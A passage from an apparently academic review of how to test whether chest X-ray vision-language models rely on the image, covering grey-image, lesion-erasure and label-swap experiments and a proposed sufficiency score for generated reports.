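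More recently, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed the image altogether and concluded that the generated reports are sensitive to visual input (*Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*). But removing the image is an easy test to pass, as an experiment on question answering shows. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), none of nine models reported a finding when the image was plain grey, and all nine responded with a request for a better image. When researchers erased only the abnormality from the same images, the models still reported it in 42.1% to 56.8% of cases. Some of these answers may result from traces of the editing, but a test using only a grey image would have missed them all.

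Swapping in an X-ray with the opposite label is also a harder test. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions. One answered yes whatever the image, and four kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap.

Liu and colleagues propose a similar test for written reports, using one image that keeps only the abnormality and another with only the abnormality removed. For the first image, they calculate

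sufficiency = (1 if the target label is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − share of the other labels reported)

A model that reports an effusion for every patient would pass this part whenever the target is an effusion, so catching this error requires the image with the effusion removed. The formula also gives only a small penalty for habitually adding other findings. With 14 labels, a model that adds atelectasis to an image showing only an effusion still scores 1 − 1/13, or 0.92.
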